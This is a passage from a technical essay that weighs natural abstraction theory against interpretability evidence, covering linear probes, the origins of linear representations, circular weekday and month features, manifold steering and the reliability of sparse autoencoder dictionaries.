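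The natural latent conditions apply equally to all of these arrangements. Every theorem above would still hold if interpretability researchers had found seasons stored along spirals.

A failed linear probe does not refute the theorem, because the theorem guarantees that Alice's variable is a function of Bob's but does not limit how complicated that function is. Let Alice's concept be a single bit a, with value 0 or 1. Suppose Bob is a network with two neurons. The first holds an irrelevant random bit r. The second holds 0 if r and a are equal and 1 if they differ. The concept is fully present, since a is 0 when the neurons match and 1 when they don't. But neither neuron alone gives any information about a, and no straight line separates (0, 0) and (1, 1) from (0, 1) and (1, 0). The best linear probe gets three of the four cases right, or 75%, compared with 50% for guessing. With more neurons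 mixed in the same way, its accuracy falls towards 50%.

One could use a more powerful probe, but success would then mean less, because a powerful enough probe can find almost any concept in almost any network. Researchers met this problem in causal abstraction, where they try to match the internal states of a network to the steps of a simple algorithm. They proved that if the map between the two can be arbitrarily complex, then under reasonable assumptions any network matches any algorithm. In one of their experiments, language models with random weights perfectly matched an algorithm for a task that the models could not perform.

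The 2023 review made the encoding objection in similar terms. Its example was a one-way permutation, a scrambling that is easy to carry out and practically impossible to undo. Information theory counts the scrambled version as equivalent to the original because it contains all the same information, although nobody could use it to recover the original. The review pointed out that when people say two minds share a concept, they mean that translating between the minds would be fairly easy. It doubted that information theory alone could state that claim. It also noted that the universality claim in interpretability covers circuits, the computations that connect features, as well as information.

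Wentworth agreed completely and said that encoding had been the main focus of the past month's work. The problem was still unsolved more than two years later, when *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025) described the question of how networks represent structure in their environment as wide open. The reviewers also objected that the older theorems covered only infinite distances, whereas a gear's speed matters a few feet away but not in another galaxy. Wentworth agreed with that too, and the natural latent theorems now include explicit error bounds for finite cases.

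The theory offers some guidance on form. According to *The Plan − 2025 Update*, the conditions can to some extent determine how to split a large summary into parts. The summary of an electronic circuit, for instance, separates into wires and transistors because each part is natural over a different physical chunk of the circuit. That could favour keeping two concepts as separate variables over mixing them, as the two-neuron network did, but it leaves open whether each variable gets a direction, a curve or something else. The plan also mentions in passing that applying commutative diagrams (a tool for checking that two routes through a calculation agree) to neural networks gives sparse activations as an approximate solution. This is the closest it comes to a link with the features that interpretability researchers study, but the remark concerns sparsity rather than directions.

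### A shared feature that is not a natural latent

The two-neuron network has a concept that qualifies but no linear feature for it. A network can also have a linear feature for a concept that doesn't qualify. For example, suppose each document in a collection is split into a first half, X₁, and a second half, X₂. Both halves are in the same language, which is French or English with equal probability. Each half is formal or casual with equal probability, and the two halves match in tone 90% of the time. Language and tone are unrelated. In symbols, X₁ = (A, B) and X₂ = (A, B′), where A is the language and B and B′ are the two tones.

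Suppose two networks each store language along the same direction. The feature is linear, and any test that compares it across the networks will give a perfect score. Language is also perfectly redundant, since either half of a document reveals it. But it does not mediate between the halves, because someone who knows that a document is in French can still learn about the tone of the second half by reading the first. Doing so reduces their uncertainty about that tone from 1 bit to 0.469 bits, so language leaves 0.531 bits of dependence unmediated.

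Adding the tone of the first half fixes mediation, because the pair (A, B) is all of X₁, but it breaks redundancy, because knowing the second half still leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty about that tone. This example has no exact natural latent. Each half would have to determine it with certainty, and language, the only thing that meets this condition, fails mediation.

The example is a little unfair to the theory, because each half has only one clue about tone. Suppose instead that each author has a consistent style, formal or casual, and that each clue matches the style 94.7% of the time. Two clues then agree 90% of the time, as before. Language and style together mediate exactly, and the redundancy error shrinks as the clues accumulate:

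| Candidate variable | Clues per half | Mediation error (bits) | Redundancy error (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 1 | 0.531 | 0 |
| Language and tone of first half | 1 | 0 | 0.469 |
| Language and author's style | 1 | 0 | 0.298 |
| Language and author's style | 5 | 0 | 0.008 |

With five clues in each half, language and style together are very nearly a natural latent. Language alone is worse than before, because it fails to mediate almost a full bit of the dependence between the halves. The direction the two networks share is one component of a natural latent, not a natural latent itself.

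A defender could say that language is natural *given* style. For someone who already knows the style, language mediates between the two halves, and both halves reveal it. Similarly, *Why Care About Natural Latents?* suggests that everyday concepts such as cars and trees are more complicated structures built from several natural latents, and mentions work on pairs of latents that are each natural given the other. This seems a reasonable way to develop the theory. But if "tree" is such a structure, a single direction that responds to trees is not yet what the theory describes.

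### Direct tests so far

Wentworth hoped to have efficient algorithms for finding natural abstractions in simulated environments by mid-2022, but reported at the end of that year that this basically hadn't happened. Wentworth and Jeffery Andrade had each tried to compute natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a simple local rule, but had basically failed. These failures are not evidence that natural abstractions don't exist, but computing them would presumably be harder in a real environment such as a forest, which is far more complex than the Game of Life.

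Wentworth got better results with an image generator, a network that turns a short list of input numbers into a picture. He measured how much each part of the picture changed when the input numbers changed slightly, and found the combinations of inputs with the largest effects. Distant parts of the picture depended strongly on the same few combinations, which resembles redundancy, and were otherwise roughly independent, which resembles mediation. When two separately trained generators produced nearly the same picture, the ways in which it could change were also roughly the same in both.

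Wentworth described this as rough heuristic testing, not a test of carefully derived predictions. It also revealed little about the inside of either network, since very different networks can respond to small changes in the same way. The results came out as directions because the method uses a linear approximation of how the network responds to tiny changes. That approximation is linear however the network stores its concepts, so the results are not evidence for linear features.

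Wentworth also tried an idea on a simple classifier for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. A handful of images that the network got wrong, or only just got right, dominated the results, and the effect Wentworth had been looking for mattered little. In the 2023 exchange with the reviewers, Wentworth said that some checks on MNIST networks the previous summer had used the older idea of information at a distance, not redundancy or minimal mediators.

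The reviewers proposed a closer test on the same digits. One would first train a model of which images are likely, then train a second function to summarise each image as briefly as possible while keeping the pixels independent given the summary. If the theory is right, the summary should contain little beyond the digit and something about the handwriting. Wentworth liked the idea. The reviewers acknowledged problems, including 784 separate independence conditions (one per pixel) and quantities that may be too hard to compute. A correct summary might also be unreadable because of the encoding problem.

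*The Plan − 2025 Update* describes seeking feedback mainly by checking whether the mathematics fits ordinary physical systems. None of these efforts included measuring both errors for a feature inside a trained network.

To do that for a language model, a researcher could choose the observables before looking at any features, such as two passages from the same document with a gap between them. The redundancy error is the uncertainty about the feature's value that remains after reading either passage alone. To estimate the mediation error, the researcher would train two predictors of the second passage, one given only the feature's value and the other given the first passage as well. The second predictor's advantage, in bits, estimates how much of the dependence between the passages the feature doesn't account for.

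Almost any single feature would fail badly on mediation, because the first passage also contains information about names, topic and style. The researcher would have to look for a small set of features that each passage determines and that leaves little dependence between the passages. The same measurements on random directions and on untrained networks would provide a baseline for judging a good score. Any comparison between networks would also need a limit on the decoder's complexity, fixed in advance.

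The researcher could then check whether the sets with low scores on both errors carry over to networks with other designs and training data more reliably than the sets with high scores.

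## Why do networks store concepts as directions?

Natural abstraction theory makes no prediction about how a network stores a concept, so it can't explain why so many concepts are stored as directions. The leading explanation is based on how a language model predicts the next word. If that explanation is right, concepts will tend to become directions whether or not they are natural abstractions.

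### The weak and strong forms

The interpretability researcher Lewis Smith separated the weak and strong forms of the linear representation hypothesis in 2024. In the weak form, networks represent some features as directions, though in practice people usually mean many. In the strong form, networks represent all or nearly all features this way. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* adopts the distinction and notes that the weak form is hard to refute, because a defender can always reply that a curved feature wasn't one of the "some". It recommends making each claim about one feature, in one layer of one network, on one dataset. Researchers should also specify whether they mean that the network forms the direction or that it uses it. Probes test the first claim, and experiments that change the activations test the second.

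One of the best probing results comes from OthelloGPT, a model trained on records of moves in the board game Othello. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes on the model's activations to tell black pieces from white ones, but these were only 62–75% accurate. They then trained probes to tell whether a piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, and these were 99% accurate at the fourth of seven layers, according to the survey.

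The first probes failed for the same reason as the probe on the two-neuron network in the previous section. A piece is black if it belongs to the player about to move and that player is black, or if it belongs to the opponent and the opponent is black. Colour therefore depends on whether two bits match, and the network had formed a direction for ownership, which is only one of those bits.

Researchers test whether a network uses a direction by steering, which means pushing the activations along that direction and checking whether the output changes to match. When Templeton and colleagues increased the strength of the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, the model's answers shifted towards the bridge. The survey also lists successful steering for sentiment, toxicity and political leaning. It describes a test of six properties, including truthfulness and refusal, in a 28-layer model,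 where probing and steering both worked best at layer 15.

According to the hypothesis, the vectors for different features also add up. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, tested this in an image network. They added the activations for a picture of an elephant to those for a picture of a pink ball, and the sum closely resembled the activations for a picture of both. Across ten examples, the resemblance was far above the baseline (p < 10⁻⁵). Adding the pictures' pixels had no such effect (p ≈ 0.88), so the additivity comes from the network, not the images. Ten examples is a small sample, but together with the probing and steering results, it leaves little reason to doubt the weak form.

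### From a dot product to a direction

A language model ends with a simple calculation. It has one output vector for every word in its vocabulary, and it scores each word by taking the dot product of that vector with the final layer's activations. A function called the softmax then turns the scores into probabilities, by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the total. If h is the list of final activations and u is a word's output vector, then

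P(word) = exp(h · u) / total.

The total is the same for every word, so it cancels when we compare two of them:

ln [P(queen) / P(king)] = h · (u_queen − u_king).

The left-hand side, the log-odds of "queen" against "king", is a linear function of the activations, no matter how complicated the layers that produced them are.

Suppose there are only two final activations, and the output vectors are (0, 0) for "king", (1, 2) for "queen" and (3, 1) for "prince". We rewrite a sentence so that it is about a woman instead of a man. This adds 2 to the log-odds of "queen" against "king", and makes no difference to "prince" against "king", since both are male. If the activations change by (a, b), then

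a + 2b = 2 and 3a + b = 0.

The only solution is (−0.4, 1.2).

Adding 2 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 7.4. If "queen" and "king" were equally likely before, "queen" is now 7.4 times as likely as "king". If "king" was ten times as likely, the odds of "queen" rise from 0.1 to 0.74. The two sentences may start with very different activations, but the change is (−0.4, 1.2) in both, and a change that is the same in every sentence is a direction. A real vocabulary gives tens of thousands of such equations for a few thousand unknowns. One change can rarely satisfy them all exactly, so the direction is only approximate.

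The argument depends on the concept shifting the log-odds by the same amount in every sentence, which it doesn't always do. In a chess commentary, learning that the player is a woman hardly affects whether she will move her king or her queen. If we treat that effect as zero, both equations have zero on the right-hand side, and the activations in this tiny example don't change. The dot product can only turn a regular pattern into a direction if the pattern is already in the language.

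### Jiang and colleagues' theory

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran et al., 2024) develops this kind of argument into a set of theorems. It models language using a list of yes-or-no concepts, which may depend on one another. Each possible next word corresponds to a yes or no for every concept, so "king" and "queen" might differ only in gender. The text so far fixes some concepts and leaves the others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but not gender. Predicting the next word then means predicting the open concepts from the fixed ones.

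A concept is called linear if, for every pair of words that differ only in that concept, the difference between the two words' output vectors points in the same direction. A similar definition applies to contexts, using the activations of contexts that differ only in that concept.

Under their first theorem, if the model gives a concept the same log-odds in every context that leaves the concept open, then the difference vectors are parallel, at least within the space that those contexts span. The reasoning is similar to the example above, except that the equations come from many contexts instead of many words. The condition holds if all the concepts are statistically independent, but real language often violates it. For example, a sentence about a ruler and a sentence about a nurse may both leave gender open, but readers would give different odds that the person is a woman.

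The second part of the theory doesn't need this condition. It concerns gradient descent, which trains a network by adjusting its numbers in small steps to reduce its errors. When a sentence determines a concept's value, every word with the wrong value should have a probability of zero. But the softmax, which converts the network's scores into probabilities, never gives exactly zero. If the right word scores 5 points higher than a wrong one, the wrong word is still about 0.7% as likely as the right one, and a 10-point gap reduces this to about 0.005%. Training therefore keeps increasing the gap by stretching the difference vectors along whatever direction separates the two kinds of context.

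Imagine that the difference between "king" and "queen" starts at (0, 1) and the difference between "actor" and "actress" starts in the opposite direction, at (0, −1). Training then moves both the same way along the first axis. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. When the two differences reach (3, 1) and (3, −1), their cosine similarity is 0.8, and at (10, 1) and (10, −1) it is 0.98. Jiang and colleagues prove that it approaches 1 in a simplified version of the training problem that keeps the contexts' activations fixed. If the activations and word vectors train together from suitable starting values, the context directions also line up with the word directions. The proofs cover only part of what a real language model has to learn.

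To test whether the effect appears outside the simplified problem, they simulated languages with three to seven concepts, choosing the probabilities and the dependencies between concepts at random. They hid some concepts in each example and trained a model to predict the values of all of them. The average cosine similarity between output-vector differences for the same concept was between 0.97 and 0.997. The concepts also stayed linear, or reasonably so, when the training data omitted some combinations of concepts and when the model had fewer dimensions.

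They also tested LLaMA-2, a real language model. They took book passages in both French and Spanish and averaged the difference between the activations for the two versions. They compared this average with 27 word-level concepts, and the closest matches were also translation concepts. The alignment was much weaker than in the simulations, which they attribute partly to the complexity of natural language.

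The simulations used arbitrary concepts. When a concept was hidden, the visible ones usually left its value uncertain, so it failed the redundancy condition over the context and the next word, but it still became a direction. We should therefore expect this kind of training to produce linear features even for concepts that are not natural latents.

### Which concepts become directions?

A defender of abstraction theory can accept that the softmax and gradient descent explain why networks store concepts as directions, and reply that structure in the data explains which concepts they store this way. Jiang and colleagues begin with a list of concepts and show that a model will store them linearly, but they don't explain why language has those concepts and not others. Hundreds of word pairs differ by gender in a regular way, whereas dividing the vocabulary arbitrarily into two halves produces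 no regular difference.

There is good evidence that the training data matters. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied 24 factual relations, such as a country and its capital or a musician and their instrument. For each relation, they fitted a single linear map from the model's activations for the subject ("Miles Davis") to its final activations just before the answer ("trumpet"). They then used the map to edit the subject's activations to try to change the answer, for example to "guitar". They measured how linear each relation was by how often these edits worked.

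The success of the edits was strongly correlated (r = 0.82) with how often the subject and the answer appeared together in the training text. Relations became almost perfectly linear above about 1,000 joint appearances for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for the smaller OLMo-1B. It didn't matter whether these appearances came early or late in training. Merullo and colleagues also used measures of linearity to estimate how often an answer occurred in the training text, and their estimates were within a factor of ten about 70% of the time. These findings are correlational, though, and nobody has yet shown that frequency causes a relation to become linear.

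In one exception, OLMo-7B could name a star's constellation 84% of the time when given a few examples, but edits using a linear map worked only 44% of the time. Stars and their constellations appeared together in the training data only about 21 times on average. So the model had most of the information, but no single linear map captured it.

This supports the defender's reply, but it doesn't show that the structure of the data matches the structure of the world. A star's constellation is as definite a fact as a country's capital, but people write more about capitals. The directions in a language model partly reflect what the people who wrote its training text found worth mentioning.

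Klindt and colleagues offer a more direct link. They assume that a set of hidden variables generates the data, such as the presence or absence of an elephant in a picture. They draw on theory showing that a network trained to classify the data will recover those variables, up to a linear transformation, if training reaches the best possible solution and the task depends on all of them. That would be close to what abstraction theory needs, because the network's features would correspond to variables in the world. But they acknowledge that the assumption is controversial and "akin to positing the existence of an ideal Platonic reality". They also describe a version in which the variables are just features that someone can extract from the data. The mathematics works for both versions, so we can't use it to determine which is true.

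Supporters of abstraction theory can't count the directions themselves as evidence. The simpler explanation, however, starts by assuming the concepts, and its derivation applies only to the final layer. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* points out that experiments find the clearest linear features in the middle layers and that non-linear features turn up most often in the last. One suggestion is that directions make information easy for later layers to retrieve, but the survey calls this largely speculative.

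### Days of the week in a circle

The strong form of the hypothesis has less support than the weak one. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week in order around a circle, and do the same for the months.

A point on a circle has two coordinates. If Monday is at 0° and each day is about 51° further round, a dot product with Monday's direction gives 0.62 for both Tuesday and Sunday. A second direction, at right angles to the first, separates them, giving 0.78 for one and −0.78 for the other. The two coordinates aren't separate features, because knowing one narrows the other to at most two values. Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together. Real features meet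 this definition only to a degree, and the circles were among the highest-scoring candidates in GPT-2.

The researchers then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. The researchers replaced a model's position on the circle with another day's position and set the rest of the layer's activations to their average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as effectively as replacing the whole layer. GPT-2 also has the circles but got only 8 weekday questions right, so a model can have a circle without being able to calculate with it.

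These results refute the claim that every feature is a single direction, but not the claim that activations are sums of features, because each circle lies in a plane and the network can add a point on it to its other features. Engels and colleagues say their circles are still linear in this broader sense. The GRU, an older kind of network, is harder to reconcile with this view. According to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, it can store a token's position in concentric layers, like those of an onion.

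The explanation for the circles is much like the one for directions. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) starts from simple word-embedding models, in which the dot product of two words' vectors roughly tracks how much more often the words appear together than by chance. For the names of two months, the dot product depends almost entirely on how far apart the months are in the year. Suppose it is 1 for a month with itself, 0.87 for neighbouring months, 0.5 for months two apart and −1 for months six apart. Twelve vectors of length 1, spaced 30° apart around a circle, have these dot products. The pattern in real text is less regular, which adds smaller ripples to the circle. The predicted shapes closely matched those in embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in large language models.

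The same theory predicts that historical years lie along an open curve, but that a linear probe can still recover the year, with smaller errors as it uses more dimensions. A successful linear probe therefore doesn't show that the network stores a quantity along a straight line, which weakens some of the probing evidence for simple directions.

### Steering along the curve

If a feature is curved, pushing the activations in a straight line could produce activations the network doesn't normally produce. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues tested this in Llama 3.1 8B in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026). They averaged the activations for each day, month, letter or age, and drew a smooth curve through the averages. Then they moved the activations from one value to another, either along the curve or in a straight line.

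Moving along the curve from Monday to Thursday shifted the model's answer through Tuesday and Wednesday. Steering in a straight line often made the answer jump between days that aren't adjacent, and sometimes gave unrelated words more probability than any day. The table shows how well distances between activations match distances between the model's answers, and how far the answers stray from the model's normal ones during steering (lower is better).

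| Concept | Match along curve | Match in straight line | Straying along curve | Straying in straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Wurgaft and colleagues also worked in reverse, searching for activations that would make the answers change smoothly. The paths they found followed the curve more closely than a straight line did.

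Three other papers from 2026 point to the same conclusion. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, researchers steered a model's representation of a bell-shaped distribution towards a different average. Steering in a straight line made the distribution much too wide, while steering along the curve formed by the model's representations kept its shape. *Curveball Steering* reports that different regions of one model's activation space respond best to different steering directions. In *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, Oozeer, Raval and colleagues treat straight and curved steering as shortest paths under different definitions of distance. They learn a suitable definition without a label for each prompt.

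A smooth curve through the points for the seven days doesn't show that the network uses the space between them. Engels and colleagues had found that phrases like "very early on Tuesday" shift the activations slightly towards Monday, which suggested that the circle represents time continuously. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) found similar shifts, but they were at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of about the same size. Steering the activations halfway to the next day changed the model's prediction of an hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large push in a direction outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours.

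Gupta and colleagues also repeated the steering experiment at layer 2, where Wurgaft and colleagues had used layer 28. The smooth transitions became steps, with little change near each day and rapid change in between. When a prompt was ambiguous between two days, the activations moved along one day's line towards the centre of the circle, instead of around the circle towards the other day. They conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to lie in a ring. They caution that weekdays are themselves discrete, so a concept like colour might behave differently.

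This makes the circle less of a problem for the linear hypothesis than it first appeared. Each day seems to have its own direction, with a strength that falls as the model becomes less certain. The surrounding text mostly shifts all seven days by the same vector, as it should if activations are sums. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* offers a reason for the circle by showing that features that tend to occur together can form one when a network stores them in superposition. But the arithmetic experiments suggest that models use the days' positions around the circle, which a list of seven unrelated directions would leave out.

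### Does curvature count against abstraction theory?

Curved features are evidence against the strong linear hypothesis, but not directly against natural abstraction theory, which is equally compatible with circular and linear features.

Curvature matters more for the practical goal of translating an AI's concepts into human ones. A translation that assumes straight lines could work near familiar examples but fail between them, as steering along straight lines did. Steering a model towards a concept would first require learning the concept's shape.

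*The World Inside Neural Networks*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, argues more optimistically that these shapes reflect the structure of the world, which reaches the network through its training data. The year is a cycle, for example, and networks represent the months as a ring. But networks also pick up structure that isn't in the world. In another of their experiments, Wurgaft and colleagues assigned arbitrary words to the squares of a five-by-five grid and gave a language model a long list of words from a random walk across it. The model's activations for those words came to form a grid, even though the experimenters had made up the arrangement.

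An experiment by Karkada and colleagues is more relevant to abstraction theory than the shapes themselves. They deleted every joint appearance of two months from the statistics of English Wikipedia, then computed word embeddings from what was left. The months (excluding May, which is also a verb) still formed a circle in the right order. Their associations with other words had preserved the information, since "ski" appears more often with December than with August, and "beach" appears more often with August. A few strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the circle, but number words were not.

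Their explanation resembles a natural latent, although they don't use the term. In their model, the time of year influences each word separately, so words are independent once the time of year is known, which is mediation. The deletion experiment shows that many different words carry information about the time of year, which is at least part of redundancy. A single word is a weak clue, but a large enough group could determine the time of year almost completely, much as a batch of rolls reveals a die's bias. However, mediation is an assumption of their model, and they did not measure the error in either mediation or redundancy. Still, the time of year is a good candidate for a natural abstraction because it affects so much else, from snow to hurricanes. Networks also arrange the days of the week in a circle, even though the week is a human convention.

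## Do sparse dictionaries recover the concepts a network uses?

A probe can only find a concept that a researcher already had in mind. Sparse autoencoders produce a long list of directions before anyone has named a concept, so much of the evidence that networks are full of recognisable concepts comes from them. These lists support natural abstraction theory only if the entries are the network's own concepts. If the autoencoder creates them, their resemblance to human concepts is poor evidence about the network and even worse evidence about the world.

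### How a sparse autoencoder works

The encoder takes the network's activations, x, and computes a strength for each dictionary entry, setting negative values to zero:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc).

The decoder multiplies each entry's direction by its strength and adds up the results:

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec.

The columns of W_dec are the directions in the dictionary, and the two b terms are learned offsets. The original network stays fixed while the autoencoder adjusts its own numbers to reduce

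loss = |x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …).

The first term is the error in the rebuilt activations. The second is the sparsity penalty, and a larger λ leaves fewer entries active. The directions usually have length 1, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions to compensate.

The French legal text from the two-neuron example had activations of (3.4, 1.2). Suppose the dictionary contains the directions for French, law and code, and the encoder takes dot products with those same directions. The dot products are 3 for French, 2 for law and −3.4 for code, and the ReLU turns the −3.4 into 0. The decoder returns exactly (3.4, 1.2), so the only loss is the penalty of 5λ.

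Many newer autoencoders replace the penalty with a top-k rule, which keeps the k largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) uses this rule on a transformer trained on neural recordings. A variant called BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of inputs, so some inputs can use more entries than others. Another, JumpReLU, learns a threshold for each entry.

### What it assumes before seeing any data

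All of these designs describe activations as a sum of fixed directions with positive strengths, only a few of which are active at once. The researcher also chooses the dictionary's size and how sparse it should be.

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for assuming sparsity. The first is an old hypothesis that many of the variables that describe the world are absent most of the time. The second is that many different sets of 4,096 strengths would give the same 512 activations, so it is generally impossible to work out the strengths from the activations unless nearly all the strengths are zero.

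Sparsity alone doesn't make each neuron represent a single concept. Bricken and colleagues trained networks to have very few active neurons, but individual neurons still responded to unrelated things, even when only one was active at a time. They explain this with an example that has a single on-off neuron and four equally common features, A to D, each of which determines the next word. If the neuron detects only A, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it detects "A or B", the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.69, so training favours the mixture. They argue that a sparse autoencoder avoids this particular problem because it minimises squared error instead of prediction loss.

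*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together in the data, no method based only on reconstructing activations can reliably separate them without further assumptions.

Bricken and colleagues asked whether models are fundamentally composed of features or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description". They took no position, though they thought that similar features in different models supported the first view.

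### From 512 neurons to Claude 3 Sonnet

Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. One of its neurons responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The researchers trained autoencoders on 8 billion samples of the layer's activations, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries, and examined one dictionary of 4,096 entries in detail.

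Some entries matched a clear set of tokens, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences. For these, the researchers could calculate how much more likely those tokens were when the entry was active. They also examined the entries' effects on the model's output, and concluded that several were specific causal units that didn't correspond to any single neuron. The dictionary's training hadn't used the model's output, so this was an independent check.

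To find out whether the method would work on a large model, Templeton and colleagues in 2024 trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. Each explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Many entries were dead, meaning that they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. Dead entries made up 2% of the smallest dictionary and 65% of the largest, which left the largest with about 12 million working entries.

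To test whether features were interpretable, the researchers behind "Scaling Monosemanticity" had another model, Claude 3 Opus, grade roughly 1,000 passages for each of four features, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. When a feature was strongly active, the passage nearly always matched the feature's description. Weak activations were less specific. For example, the bridge feature responded weakly to other San Francisco landmarks. The researchers chose these four features because they were easy to describe, so the grades are not typical of the whole dictionary. They tested for causal effects by steering the model with the bridge feature.

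The grading showed that the bridge is usually present when the feature is active. Templeton and colleagues had more trouble measuring the reverse, whether the feature is active whenever the bridge is present.

### Splitting and absorption

That gap matters because the sparsity penalty can leave an entry inactive when its concept is present. In the French legal text, using separate entries for French and law incurs a penalty of 5λ. A single entry for "French legal text", pointing along (3.4, 1.2), reconstructs the activations just as well with a strength of √(3.4² + 1.2²), or about 3.6, so its penalty is only about 3.6λ. A small dictionary doesn't have room for an entry for every such combination, but a large one does, and adding those entries lowers the penalty.

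One result is feature splitting, in which several narrower entries in a larger dictionary replace an entry from a smaller one. "French" might become "French law", "French cooking" and so on. The other is feature absorption. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, give the example of an entry for words that start with L, which may not be active on "lion" because a separate entry for "lion" is active instead. Someone who used the first entry to detect words starting with L would miss "lion" without warning.

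Bricken and colleagues could describe the same 512 neurons with 512 dictionary entries or 131,072. Their method doesn't show that either is the number of concepts the network uses, so bigger dictionaries don't simply reveal finer detail in a fixed list of concepts. Paulo and Belrose also cite evidence that a "meta" autoencoder can break entries down into still more specific ones.

More training data doesn't reliably reduce absorption either. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with others trained on 500 million. Those trained on less data often had less absorption.

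Entries can still be meaningful despite both effects, as "French legal text" is. But if the dictionary has that entry because it lowers the penalty, its presence doesn't show that the network treats French legal text as a unit.

### Different seeds, different dictionaries

If a network had one true list of features and autoencoders could find it, two autoencoders trained on the same network should find the same list. Paulo and Belrose tested this on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. They trained two autoencoders with 32,768 entries each on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. The autoencoders differed only in their random seed, which sets their starting values.

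They paired the entries one to one, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction, making the paired directions as similar as possible. An entry counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each pairing. Only 42% of entries were shared, and in Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of 131,000 entries, only 30% were. When they trained nine autoencoders on Pythia, about 35% of the entries in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight.

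An entry can have a clear human label and still depend on the seed. One unmatched entry was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a model given that description could predict fairly accurately when the entry would be active (a score of 0.865 out of 1). Its closest partner in the other dictionary was active on fragments of longer words, and the two directions had a similarity of only 0.10.

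The overlap varies with the type of autoencoder. Earlier studies that used smaller dictionaries and the older penalty had found more than 90% overlap in GPT-2. Paulo and Belrose confirmed that this penalty gives more stable entries than the top-k rule. Longer training increased the overlap, while larger dictionaries reduced it. They concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activations rather than a complete list of the features a model uses.

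The dictionaries may just need more data. Ghosh and colleagues found that in Gemma-2-2B, the share of entries that closely matched those of the 500-million-token dictionary rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million. The quality of the rebuilt activations came close to that of the larger run much sooner. They also proved that dictionaries will converge on the same entries as data increases if several conditions hold. One of these conditions, that there is a single best dictionary apart from the order of its entries, is itself in doubt.

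Defenders reasonably reply that two dictionaries can represent the same information with different directions. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) tested this with artificial data containing 100 known features. Eighty had their own directions, and the other 20 lay in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly from every seed. Each of the 20 reappeared only about 25% of the time, because many different sets of directions can describe the same plane, but the plane was similar from seed to seed. According to Ghosh and colleagues' summary of this work, the unstable features in real dictionaries also contribute little to rebuilding the activations or to the model's predictions.

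This reply fits natural abstraction theory quite well, since the theory is about information, regardless of how it is encoded. But it means that individual dictionary entries can no longer be the unit of comparison. If only the plane is reproducible, the human-sounding label on a direction within it may depend on the random seed.

### Random networks and random dictionaries

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models whose learned weights they had replaced with random numbers. The models had 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one version they kept the learned word embeddings, and in another they randomised those too. As a control, they fed a trained model fresh noise in place of each word's embedding, so the same word had a different input each time it appeared.

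For each autoencoder, a language model wrote descriptions of 100 entries from examples of the text that activated them. It then used each description to judge whether the activating words in new text were marked correctly. In the largest model, scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. Measures of how well the autoencoder rebuilt the activations were also often similar for the trained and random networks.

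Heap and colleagues suggest that language may already be sparse, since any given word or topic is absent from most text, and that a random network can preserve this structure. An autoencoder could then find an entry for a particular word even if the network had learned nothing about it. If so, the dictionary partly describes the text. A supporter of abstraction theory might be content with that, but it isn't evidence that the network has formed the concept.

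Heap and colleagues did find one difference between trained and random networks, in how widely each entry's activity was spread over different words. The spread increased in later layers of trained networks, as expected if later features are more abstract, while entries in random networks tended to stay tied to one or a few words. Two earlier comparisons had also favoured trained networks. Bricken and colleagues' interpretability scores distinguished trained one-layer models from random ones, and autoencoders extracted far more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones.

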